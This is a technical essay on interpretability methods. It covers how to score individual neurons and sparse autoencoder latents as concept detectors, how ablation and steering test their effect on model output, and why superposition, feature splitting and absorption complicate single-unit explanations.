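Gurnee and colleagues warn that style or topic could influence the scores on their parliamentary language data. For example, a neuron that responds only to French parliamentary speech would score well as a French neuron. A neuron that responds to parliamentary speech in general would not, because the data contains parliamentary speech in all nine languages.

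### An order for the checks

It makes sense to fix the labelled set before ranking anything, and to save the slower checks for the few neurons at the top:

1. List the concepts most easily confused with the target: a broader one, a narrower one and one that often occurs with it. Collect examples that separate each from the target, add random text, and keep the groups apart when reporting false positives.
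2. Rank the neurons, then relabel by hand a random sample from each of the four cells of the confusion matrix for the top few. If the apparent true positives are often wrong, correct the labels and rank again.
3. If the ranking used pooled activations, score the top neurons on single tokens.
4. Run those neurons on millions of tokens of ordinary text and read 100 random activations above the cut-off, not the 100 strongest. The share that contain the concept estimates precision on such text to within about 0.10, without labelling the rest. It gives no estimate of recall.
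5. Repeat the previous step with the same cut-off on a corpus from a different source.

A neuron that fails may still track something worth knowing, as the heading and sport neurons do. But if a researcher renames its concept after reading its activations, they need to test the new name on text they didn't use to choose it.

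## Whether high-scoring neurons affect the output

Testing a neuron on new text shows what activates it, but not how it affects the model's output. A neuron's incoming weights determine its activation, and its outgoing weights determine what that activation adds to the hidden state. Classification scores don't depend on the outgoing weights, so two neurons whose activations are always the same get the same score, even if one has outgoing weights of zero and can't affect the output. In experiments, the highest-scoring neuron for a concept has sometimes had a large effect on the output, but many other neurons with good scores had little or no measurable effect.

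### How ablation works

Researchers usually measure an ablation's effect by the change in the model's loss. The loss is the average of −ln(p) over the tokens in a text, where p is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. A loss of 3.00 corresponds to a typical probability of e^−3.00, or 0.050. If ablating a neuron raises the loss by 8%, to 3.24, the typical probability falls to 0.039.

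The result also depends on the value that replaces the activation. Gurnee and colleagues used zero, which makes sense for a neuron whose activation is normally near zero. But if a neuron averages 1 on English text and 4 on German, setting it to zero would disturb the model on English too, and some of the damage on German would come from the unusual value.

Quirke and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces a neuron's activation with its average over a reference text, in their case English. The invented neuron would then output 1 on every token. Mean ablation removes the difference between the neuron's activations on German and English but keeps the constant part, which later layers may rely on.

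### The German neuron

Quirke and colleagues individually ablated the 229 neurons in Pythia 70M whose F1 for German reached 0.85 at some point in training. Most of these neurons had no noticeable effect on the loss for German or English text. The clear exception was neuron 669 in layer 3, which also had the highest F1, at 0.97. Ablating it in the fully trained model raised the loss on German text by more than 10%.

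The neuron with the highest F1 therefore also had the largest effect of these neurons. If F1 were unrelated to the effect, the chance of this would be 1 in 229. But among the other neurons, F1 was a poor predictor of the effect.

The result for the other neurons is weaker than it sounds, because most of them classified German well only briefly. Their F1 scores peaked around checkpoint 10 and had dropped steeply by checkpoint 15. The study measured ablation effects at every tenth checkpoint, so a typical neuron in the group was measured only once while its F1 was high. At later checkpoints the neuron no longer separated German from English, so there was little reason to expect that ablating it would affect German.

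Neuron 669 allows a better comparison because it was already a good classifier by checkpoint 13 and remained one. Ablating it raised the German loss by only 0.4% at checkpoint 20 but by more than 10% at checkpoint 100, even though its F1 was already close to its maximum. The rest of the model came to depend on the neuron only after it could detect German.

### Direct and indirect effects

A neuron's contribution to the hidden state can affect the output in two ways. The direct effect is through the final step, which turns the hidden state into a score for every possible next token. The indirect effect is through later layers, whose outputs can change because they take the changed hidden state as input.

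Quirke and colleagues separated the neuron's direct and indirect effects by storing activations from one run of the model and inserting them into another. To measure the direct effect, they stored the activations of every later layer from a normal run. They then ran the model with the neuron ablated and put the stored activations back, so the later layers couldn't respond to the ablation. To measure the indirect effect, they stored the later layers' activations from an ablated run and inserted them into a run with the neuron intact.

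Both effects were large for neuron 669 on German text. Multiplying the neuron's outgoing weights by the weights that produce the token scores shows its direct effect on each token's score. In a comparison of 188 tokens that are frequent in German with 188 that are frequent in English, the neuron strongly raises the scores of the German tokens and leaves those of the English tokens almost unchanged.

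The indirect effect works partly through late-layer neurons that detect the start of a common German sequence and predict how it continues. In the trained model, they do this only if neuron 669 is active. Quirke and colleagues collected 189 three-token sequences that depend on neuron 669 and tested each one by placing 20 random common German tokens before it. Ablating the neuron more than doubled the loss on these sequences.

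This effect is much larger than the 10% on ordinary German text, but the sequences came from a search for large effects. The search also required the indirect effect to exceed the direct one, so the sequences can't show which effect matters more for German in general. They do show that an average over ordinary text can hide a much larger effect on a few predictions.

The model had learned to predict these sequences by about checkpoint 10, but ablating the neuron had almost no effect on those predictions until checkpoint 30. The model then became increasingly dependent on the neuron, although its predictions barely improved. Quirke and colleagues suspect that the dependence keeps the late neurons from firing on unrelated text that resembles a German sequence, but they didn't test this.

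### A smaller effect in a larger model

Gurnee and colleagues found that setting one French neuron to zero raised the loss on French passages by an average of 8% in Pythia 70M, but by only 0.2% in Pythia 6.9B, which has about 43 times as many neurons. Two models are too few to establish a rule, but the results are consistent with the idea that other neurons in the larger model also help process French.

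Another possible explanation is that the neuron in the larger model affects only some of the predictions that depend on the text being French. Later layers may also compensate for the missing activation, a form of self-repair that McGrath and colleagues called the hydra effect in 2023.

Ablating several French neurons together would help distinguish these explanations. Suppose ablating either of two neurons alone raises the loss by 0.2%. If ablating both raises it by 0.4%, the neurons probably contribute separately. If ablating both raises it by 5%, each probably compensates when the other is removed. The experiment should also include ablations of random sets of the same size, because removing enough neurons will damage any model. It should also measure the loss on other languages.

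A search for the smallest good classifier tends to leave out duplicate neurons, so the list of neurons to ablate may be incomplete. Gurnee and colleagues suggest iterative pruning, which removes the neurons already found and repeats the search on the rest. Comparing the direct and total effects of ablation tests for compensation by later layers. If the direct effect is large but the total effect is small, later layers have probably offset the change.

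*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (January 2026) ran joint ablations of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B on a different task, subject-verb agreement, where the model should choose "have" over "has" after a phrase such as "The secretaries near the cars". The paper selected neurons by their estimated contribution to the answer and measured the selection's faithfulness and completeness. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that remains when every other neuron is mean-ablated. Completeness is the share that remains when only the selected neurons are ablated, so despite its name, it should be low.

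About 200 neurons, counting a neuron separately at each position in the sentence, came close to the ideal values of 1 and 0. The low completeness value means that few neurons outside the set could compensate for its removal. Nobody has reported the same test for the French neurons in Pythia 6.9B, so the explanation that neurons share the work remains a hypothesis.

### Steering personality labels

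Ablation removes a neuron's normal activity, while steering sets its activation to a chosen value, often a high one, to see whether the output moves towards the concept. *Psychological Concept Neurons* steered Llama 3 8B using neurons it had ranked by average precision on 60 questionnaire statements. To push the model from one personality trait to another, it set the new trait's neurons to the 99th percentile of their activations on that trait's statements, and the original trait's neurons to the 1st percentile of their activations on statements about other traits.

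The first test changed the activations of the top 30% of neurons in layer 16, about 4,300 per trait, and measured the effect on a linear probe that predicts the trait from the hidden state. Raising the intended trait's neurons moved the probe towards that trait, with little effect on the other traits. Lowering the original trait's neurons mostly scattered the probe's answers among the four alternatives. The intended trait came up about a quarter as often as the other three combined, whereas random scattering would give about a third, so lowering alone gave no sign of steering towards the intended trait. Doing both worked best, and for some traits the probe changed to the intended answer more than 80% of the time.

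The probe's response to the intervention is weak evidence that the model uses these neurons. The probe and the ranking come from the same labels, and the intervention gives thousands of neurons values typical of the new trait. A probe trained to recognise that trait should respond to the change, whether or not later layers do.

The second test checked which word the model generated when asked to name the trait. It changed the top 30% of neurons in the whole model, about 138,000 per trait, but only at the first generated token. The effects were weaker, with a success rate of roughly 50% at best. Extraversion was the easiest trait to induce. Attempts to induce agreeableness or negative emotionality often produced "extraversion" instead, and the changes had little effect for conscientiousness and open-mindedness. When the study changed only layer 16, where the probe had moved readily, the success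 rate was close to zero.

The experiment's effect on what a probe could detect therefore differed greatly from its effect on what the model wrote. The experiment can't show how well average precision ranks neurons by their effect on the output, because the paper reports no comparison with lower-ranked or random neurons set to equally extreme values. Since 138,000 neurons were changed at once, the highest-ranked thousand might have caused most of the effect or almost none of it.

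### AUROC beside an estimated effect

*Language Model Circuits* prints an AUROC and an effect size for each neuron in the same table, which seems to be just what is needed to test whether score predicts effect. But its AUROC doesn't measure how well activations classify the text. It uses attribution scores, which estimate how much a neuron contributed to the output on a given prompt:

attribution = activation × slope of the output score with respect to that activation

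The slope comes from a simplified version of the model in which the non-linear steps are treated as linear. An AUROC of 1 therefore means the neuron's estimated contribution was higher on every prompt with the concept than on any prompt without it. This AUROC is closer to a causal measure than an ordinary one, but it is still an estimate, and the paper didn't check each neuron in the table by ablation.

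The language data consist of 54 prompts asking for the opposite of a word, with six words in each of nine languages. The paper lists a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, so each row below covers only one sign. These are some of the results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, with the average attribution as a percentage of the output score:

| Neuron | Language | AUROC | Attribution in that language | Attribution in other languages |
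| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Layer 31, neuron 742 | Hindi | 1.000 | 24.13% | 0.00% |
| Layer 31, neuron 4787 | Arabic | 1.000 | 9.42% | 0.01% |
| Layer 0, neuron 2765 | English | 1.000 | 2.59% | 0.07% |
| Layer 1, neuron 7598 | Spanish | 1.000 | 0.58% | 0.00% |
| Layer 4, neuron 12934 | Arabic | 0.927 | 2.37% | 1.15% |

Four of these neurons have a perfect AUROC, but their attributions differ by a factor of about 40. The Arabic neuron in layer 4 has a lower AUROC than the Spanish neuron but about four times its attribution. AUROC depends only on the order of the values, so it does not measure the size of an activation or an effect. A perfect score is also easier to get here than on a large dataset, because each language has only 6 positives and 48 negatives.

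The tables probably understate how often a neuron that classifies well has no effect on the output. They include only neurons whose attribution reached 0.5% of the output score on some prompt, which excludes neurons that detect the language but contribute almost nothing.

In the same paper's addition task, neuron 9428 in layer 31 tends to raise the output score when the sum ends in 5 and lower it when the sum doesn't. For sums ending in 5, its positive activations have an AUROC of 0.946, with an average attribution of 0.50% on those sums and 0.04% on the others. Its negative activations have an AUROC of 0.939, with an average attribution of 0.00% on sums ending in 5 and −0.61% on the others. Ablating the neuron only on sums ending in 5 would therefore not reveal that it lowers the score on other sums.

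Hundreds of neurons in the model strongly encode the language of the prompt, but the paper found none that controls the output language by itself. A single neuron did have a large effect on another task, which used 50 questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" The paper multiplied the activation of neuron 8079 in layer 23 by factors from 0 to 2. In most examples, this could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". The paper chose this neuron for its high attribution, so the result doesn't show that a classification score would have found it.

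### Detecting a concept and steering towards it

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) compared detection and steering more directly in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, using sparse autoencoder latents. They gave each latent an input score and an output score, both based on the 20 tokens that the latent's outgoing weights promote most. The input score is the share of the latent's strongest-activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they strongly activated the latent on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measured how much the probability of the highest-ranked token from the list rose, with a small adjustment for its rank.

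In a random sample of 100 latents from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, latents in the first half of each model tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern was reversed, and few latents scored high on both.

Latent 9508 in layer 8 of one model fires on forms of the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is 0.000005. Steering with it at moderate strength had no useful effect, and at high strength the model repeated "school", as if continuing from "primary". Latent 8827 in layer 22 promotes forms of "hair", with an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's hair. A search for latents that fire on the word "hair" could easily miss this one.

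The input score isn't an F1 score. A latent that fires just before the word "hair" could be an excellent detector of text about hair, yet have an input score of 0. The experiment therefore shows that a latent can fire on different tokens from the ones it promotes, but it doesn't show that good classifiers in general fail to steer the output.

Arad and colleagues also tested whether output scores help choose latents. Without selection, the steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 tokens from the latent's list. Keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.9 raised the average to between 1.1 and 1.4, while keeping random sets of the same size made no significant difference. Some improvement was likely because the output score and the test both count tokens from the same list.

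They therefore also used AxBench, an existing benchmark of steering methods. In layer 20 of the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B, keeping only latents with an output score of at least 0.1 raised the result from 0.293 to 0.546. In layer 31 it rose from 0.387 to 0.470. The paper reports a two- to threefold improvement because it compares the filtered results with those AxBench originally reported for sparse autoencoders, which were 0.191 and 0.140. In layer 31, most of that improvement was present before Arad and colleagues filtered any latents.

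Scores based on activations can still be useful for choosing groups of latents. *Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (Liu, Wang and Zou, 2026) compared four such scores in Gemma 2 2B and Llama 2 7B. One is the rate at which a latent fires on positive examples minus the rate at which it fires on negative examples. This difference, recall minus the false-positive rate, is also the main component of the MCC.

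They first steered with the top 100 latents, then the top 200, and so on up to 1,500. Success usually rose quickly and then levelled off or fell, so adding lower-ranked latents increased it little or reduced it. Next, they kept the top 50 and drew another 50 at random from ranks 51 to 150, repeating the draw 32 times. Some of the resulting sets steered better than the top 100, so the top 100 wasn't the best possible set. But with 32 attempts and latents of similar rank, some sets would probably have done better by chance.

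Liu and colleagues' own method adds latents that point in nearly the same direction as the top-ranked ones. It improved the success rate in all 24 comparisons, but by less than 2.5 percentage points in 21 of them. The largest gain came in steering Llama 2 away from toxic text, where the success rate was 63% without steering, 81% with latents chosen by difference of means, and 85% with the added latents. Ordinary ranking provided most of that improvement, and Liu and colleagues accept that higher-scoring latents are more likely to be effective on average.

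### What a score and an intervention each support

A small ablation effect doesn't prove that a neuron is irrelevant. Another neuron may have the same effect, later layers may compensate, or the neuron may matter only for predictions that are rare in the test text. For example, ablating neuron 669 would have a far smaller effect on average German text than on the 189 sequences. If ablating a neuron has no measurable effect, we can safely conclude only that replacing its activation with that particular value, while leaving the other neurons unchanged, made no measurable difference on the text tested.

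A large effect doesn't prove that a neuron represents the concept either. *Language Model Circuits* removed 12 neurons from its main analysis because they were active on every dataset and seemed to carry no task-specific information. One of them, neuron 4255 in layer 9, reappears in a test of how the model infers a user's gender, where its average attribution is 9.7% when the answer is non-binary and 13.5% otherwise. The AUROC of 0.012 means that the two cases are separated almost perfectly, with lower values for non-binary answers. But the neuron contributes heavily to the output in both cases, so it would be a mistake to call it a gender neuron. For this reason, when Gurnee and colleagues ablated a context neuron, the small effect on other kinds of text was as important a finding as the damage to the matching kind.

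Neuron 669's F1 of 0.97 is evidence that a single cut-off on its activation separates German from English in parliamentary text. The ablation is evidence that the trained model predicts German text worse when the neuron's activation is held at its English average. Neither result shows whether raising the activation is enough to make the model write German, which steering would test.

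## Whether a single neuron is the right thing to score

For some concepts, even the top-ranked neuron scores poorly on held-out text, so there is no obvious candidate to ablate or steer. A low best score can have several causes, and not all of them are reasons to switch to a different unit. Neurons may be the wrong unit, though. Anthropic (2023) argued that the neuron isn't "a natural unit for human understanding", because many neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated inputs.

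### Why the best neuron can score poorly

The simplest cause is that the layer contains no information about the concept. In that case a probe that uses every neuron in the layer will do badly too.

A second cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons. Some neurons must then respond to several features, and the network may spread each feature over several of these polysemantic neurons. None of them will detect the feature precisely on its own.

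The concept may also be a union of narrower ones. Suppose a labelled set has 100 athletes from each of five sports and 500 other people, and the model has one neuron per sport. Each neuron has perfect precision for "athlete" but a recall of 0.20, so its F1 is 0.33.

Finally, the concept may be an intersection of broader ones. Gurnee and colleagues give the example of living female soccer players. They found separate neurons for a person's gender and for whether the person is alive, so a model could represent this group by combining neurons it already has. Suppose 8,000 people are divided equally among the eight combinations of living or dead, female or male, and soccer player or not. A neuron that perfectly detects living people, women or soccer players fires on 4,000 people, of whom 1,000 are living female soccer players. As a classifier for that group, it has a recall of 1, a precision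 of 0.25 and an F1 of 0.40.

### The "social security" neurons

Gurnee and colleagues use neurons that fire on "social security" as their main example of superposition. Each neuron also fires on many unrelated phrases, but adding the activations of three from the same layer gave "nearly perfect separation" between "social security" and every other combination of tokens they observed.

In an invented example of why combining neurons helps, 100 of a million tokens complete the phrase "social security". Three neurons each fire on all 100 and on 2% of the other tokens, and their false positives are independent of one another.

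| Neurons that must fire together | False positives | Precision | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 20,000 | 0.005 | 0.01 |
| Two | 400 | 0.20 | 0.33 |
| Three | 8 | 0.93 | 0.96 |

If a neuron outputs 1 when it fires and 0 otherwise, requiring all three to fire is the same as requiring their sum to exceed 2.5. With real activations the two rules can differ, because a phrase that drives one neuron to 4 would pass the cut-off even if the other two did not fire. The separation Gurnee and colleagues found suggests that this seldom happens with the "social security" neurons.

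Superposition suits word pairs because only one pair can end at a given token. "Social security" and "prime factors" never end at the same position, so their contributions never add up. Gurnee and colleagues expect superposition to work less well for a feature like "is in French", which can occur alongside many others and which the model has to infer from many small clues. That would fit with the dedicated language neurons they found.

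They also looked for signs of superposition in the weights. In their idealised model, neurons that detect word pairs need large incoming weights and strongly negative biases. They measured the product of the two in every layer of all seven models, and the early layers stood out. From this they suggest that the first quarter of the feed-forward layers uses much more superposition than the rest. This indirect evidence gives a reason to expect more low single-neuron scores in early layers.

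### Comparing one neuron with several

A probe on k neurons can add their activations, so comparing its F1 with the best single neuron's helps to narrow down the cause of a low single-neuron score. It also helps to check which of the k neurons fire on each positive example.

| Cause | Best neuron's main errors | Probe on a few neurons | Neurons that fire on a positive |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Concept absent | misses and false alarms | poor, as is a probe on the whole layer | no pattern |
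| Superposition | false alarms on unrelated text | good | most or all of them |
| Union | misses | good | a different one for each kind of positive |
| Intersection | false alarms on text with part of the concept | good | all of them |

A large rise in F1 from one neuron to three therefore rules out absence but fits the other three causes. Checking which neurons fire together identifies a union, because a basketball player activates the basketball neuron but not the baseball one. As Gurnee and colleagues point out, this check can't distinguish superposition from an intersection, because in both cases the neurons fire together on positive examples.

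The next step is to look at what each neuron fires on when the others are inactive. The "social security" neurons mostly don't fire on phrases with only one of the two words, so the phrase isn't represented by a "social" neuron and a "security" neuron firing together. For other concepts, someone must judge whether a neuron's other activations have anything in common. A neuron that fires on knives, forks and spoons plausibly detects cutlery, while one that fires on dice and poetry seems polysemantic. Gurnee and colleagues admit that this distinction is currently subjective.

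Sometimes F1 rises only slowly as the probe gains neurons. For particular prefixes and suffixes, Gurnee and colleagues found no small set of neurons that worked, but a probe on many neurons was fairly accurate. They think the model may not need dedicated neurons for these because the token embedding already contains the information. A slow rise can also mean that the probe, rather than the model, is combining related signals into the concept, as may have happened with falsehood. A probe on one layer also can't detect when a model spreads a concept over several layers.

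Even a clear case of polysemantic neurons that work together doesn't prove superposition. A layer could have no more features than neurons but represent each feature as a mixture of neurons, and the scores would look the same. Gurnee and colleagues argue for superposition partly on the grounds that GPT-3 can probably recognise the names of more people than it has neurons (roughly 5 million).

### Matching several latents to one concept

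Sparse autoencoders are meant to give each feature its own unit. Each active latent adds a multiple of its own direction to a reconstruction of the model's activations, and training rewards accurate reconstructions that use few active latents. If this worked perfectly, the best latent for a concept would have an F1 near 1.

One concept is often divided among several latents, which researchers call feature splitting. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an autoencoder for Gemma 2 2B with one latent for tokens that start with a lowercase "l" and another for those that start with a capital "L". They detect splits by adding latents to a probe one at a time and counting a split whenever F1 rises by more than 0.03, a threshold they chose after inspecting examples. Adding the second latent clearly raised F1 for L but made little difference for N.

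*Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* handles splitting by matching each concept to a group of latents and counting the concept as present if any of them fires. The latents with the highest F1 may all cover the same examples, so the method picks the best latent, removes the positives it covers, and scores the remaining latents on what is left. It stops when a new latent no longer raises the group's F1.

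Suppose 100 photographs show a bird with a striped belly, and three latents fire as follows:

| Latent | Positives covered | False positives | F1 alone |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 60 | 10 | 0.71 |
| B | 52, of which A covers 50 | 0 | 0.68 |
| C | 30, none covered by A | 15 | 0.41 |

The two latents with the highest F1, A and B, have a combined F1 of 0.72. The method picks A and then C, which have a combined F1 of 0.84 if their false positives don't overlap.

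The paper tested groups of up to three latents on bird attributes and everyday objects. The groups scored higher than the best single latent in all four types of autoencoder, but well below a linear probe on the full activations. The paper also tested whether the matched latents switched on or off when photographs were edited to change one attribute. In one type of autoencoder, F1 kept rising as the number of latents grew to 2,048, but performance on the edited bird photographs peaked early and then fell sharply. So the extra latents improved the match with the labels without responding better to the attribute.

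*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* combines latents in the opposite way, counting the concept as present only if all of them fire. It ranks latents by F1 and tests the top one, the top two and so on, up to 20. For tench, a fish and one of ten image classes, the best latent in a ReLU autoencoder had an F1 of 0.446, and the top five together reached 0.768. For one-star restaurant and shop reviews, using three latents instead of one raised F1 only from 0.541 to 0.590.

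Requiring every latent to fire removes false alarms but can't recover a miss, while requiring only one to fire recovers misses but can't remove a false alarm. The best latent's precision and recall therefore suggest which rule to try.

The paper explains the gain geometrically. A ReLU latent fires on one side of a flat boundary in the space of activations, so it can't isolate a concept that has other concepts all around it. Several latents together can enclose the concept. In an artificial two-dimensional example, using seven ReLU latents raised F1 from 0.405 to 0.887. In many models, a feed-forward neuron with a positive cut-off also fires on one side of a flat boundary, so it has the same limitation.

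Whether one unit is enough depends on the type of autoencoder. A Top-K autoencoder keeps only the k highest-scoring latents for each input and sets the rest to zero, so the other latents' scores create extra boundaries for each one. With a ReLU autoencoder, 13 of the 15 concepts (ten image classes and five review ratings) got their best score from several latents. When the paper compared both types, 12 of the 15 got their best score from a single Top-K latent. Combinations had an advantage in this count because the paper seems to choose the best size by test score, and there are up to 19 combination sizes but only one single-latent score. Even a Top-K latent that scores well alone isn't an independent detector, because its firing depends on the other latents.

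### Feature absorption

A latent can have high precision and still miss some positives for no obvious reason. Chanin and colleagues found that latent 6510 in layer 3 of Gemma 2 2B has an F1 of 0.81 for tokens that start with S. It doesn't fire on "short", although the model can spell the word. Latent 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead.

The direction that latent 1085 adds to the reconstruction contains a component for "starts with S" about a fifth as large as latent 6510's. But latent 1085 fires about five times as strongly, so its total contribution is similar. Ablating it reduced the model's preference for S as the first letter of "short" far more than ablating any other latent did. After Chanin and colleagues removed the "starts with S" component from latent 1085, ablating the latent no longer had a significant effect. They call this feature absorption, because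 the narrower latent has absorbed part of the broader feature.

Absorption happens because training rewards using few latents. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are perpendicular directions of length 1. Reconstructing the word "short" with one latent for each direction takes two active latents, with activations that add up to 2. A single latent that points along the sum of both directions can produce the same reconstruction with an activation of √2, or about 1.41, so the sparsity penalty is lower.

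Chanin and colleagues reproduced this in a small simulation. The broad feature was present in 25% of inputs and the narrow one in 5%, always together with the broad one. The broad feature's latent learned to fire only when the narrow feature was absent. It therefore fired on 20% of inputs, with perfect precision, a recall of 0.80 and an F1 of 0.89. It missed every input that contained the narrow feature, but F1 doesn't distinguish this pattern from the same number of random misses.

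To measure absorption in real models, they look for tokens on which a probe detects the letter but the letter's main latents are all inactive. They count a token as a case of absorption if one other latent has a much larger ablation effect than the rest and points at least slightly in the probe's direction. They found absorption in every autoencoder they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. The measure probably underestimates absorption, because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed feature or the main latent fires weakly.

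Grouping the broad latent with the narrow one repairs absorption in the simulation. But *A Geometric View* examined 36 autoencoders for the same model and found that absorption can be spread over many latents, each accounting for about 1% of the misses. In that case, a group of three would recover very little. *A Geometric View* also disputes that the absorbing latent stands for a narrower concept inside the broader one. In one autoencoder, the main latent for S misses 682 tokens that start with S, and 306 of them activate a latent for "st" that also fires on "estanding". About half of the tokens that activate absorbing latents don't start with the letter.

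Changing the sparsity doesn't solve the problem either. Chanin and colleagues found that letter latents tend to have high precision and low recall in autoencoders with few active latents per token, and low precision and high recall in those with many. The average F1 was highest with about 25 to 50 active latents in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half, but the best number varied by letter.

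### Scoring against known features

A low F1 on a real model might only mean that the model doesn't use the researcher's concept. *SynthSAEBench* avoids this ambiguity by generating activations from 16,384 features whose directions and firings are known. The features share 768 dimensions, so they are in superposition, and some are correlated while others are hierarchical. *SynthSAEBench* then trains autoencoders with 4,096 latents and pairs each latent with the feature whose direction is most similar. The pairing doesn't use F1, so choosing the closest match doesn't inflate the F1 scores.

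The best type of autoencoder reached an average F1 of about 0.88. Linear probes trained with labels averaged 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the information needed to detect those features was available. The benchmark makes every feature a linear direction, so the autoencoders' errors can't come from features with a more complicated shape. The errors may come partly from the benchmark having four times as many features as the autoencoders have latents. This ratio is deliberate, because real models probably have more features than any autoencoder has latents.

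As in Gemma, more active latents raised recall and lowered precision. The type of autoencoder with the best reconstruction had poor F1, so accurate reconstruction did not guarantee good latents. The "MCC" in the paper is the mean correlation coefficient, not the Matthews correlation coefficient. The benchmark's levels of correlation and hierarchy are guesses about real models, and it has no feed-forward neurons to compare with the latents.

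### The case for the neuron and a fair comparison

One clear advantage of neurons is that they are part of the model. The non-linearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes training more likely to align features with neurons. Latents come from a second network and change with its width, sparsity and type. Some neurons, such as the French and German ones, also classify a concept well on their own. A few hundred neurons were enough to account for subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B.

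A neuron that looks polysemantic may detect a single pattern that people have no word for. *A Geometric View* attributes this argument to Cammarata (2026), and adds that a neuron is polysemantic only relative to a human vocabulary. An unfamiliar pattern would be hard to recognize, which may be why "prime factors" and "International Coven" seem to have nothing in common. On this view, a neuron's low F1 may be due to a poor label.

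The studies of latents described here mainly compare them with linear probes or other autoencoders, so they don't settle whether latents or neurons are the better unit. A probe can use the whole layer, so it will usually beat the best single neuron too. Chanin and colleagues' autoencoders also read the hidden state, not the feed-forward activations, so comparing their latents with neurons would change both the unit and where in the model it is measured.

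A fair comparison of neurons with autoencoder latents would start with one feed-forward layer, such as one of the 8,192-neuron layers in Pythia 1B, and train an autoencoder with 8,192 latents on those neurons' activations. Both searches would then have the same number of candidates and the same information. The researcher should tune cut-offs for both, choose units on one set of text and score them on another. Groups of neurons and groups of latents should have the same maximum size and the same rule for combining them.

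Equal numbers put autoencoders at a disadvantage, since their purpose is to provide more units than the layer has neurons. A second comparison could therefore use 65,536 latents and correct for the larger search. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders* does this by subtracting the score of an untrained autoencoder of the same width. This is better than testing a random eighth of the latents, which would probably leave out the one that best classifies the concept. For the neurons, the researcher would subtract the best score among 8,192 random mixtures of the layer's activations. If the wide autoencoder scores higher than the neurons before the subtraction but not after it, its advantage came from having more candidates.
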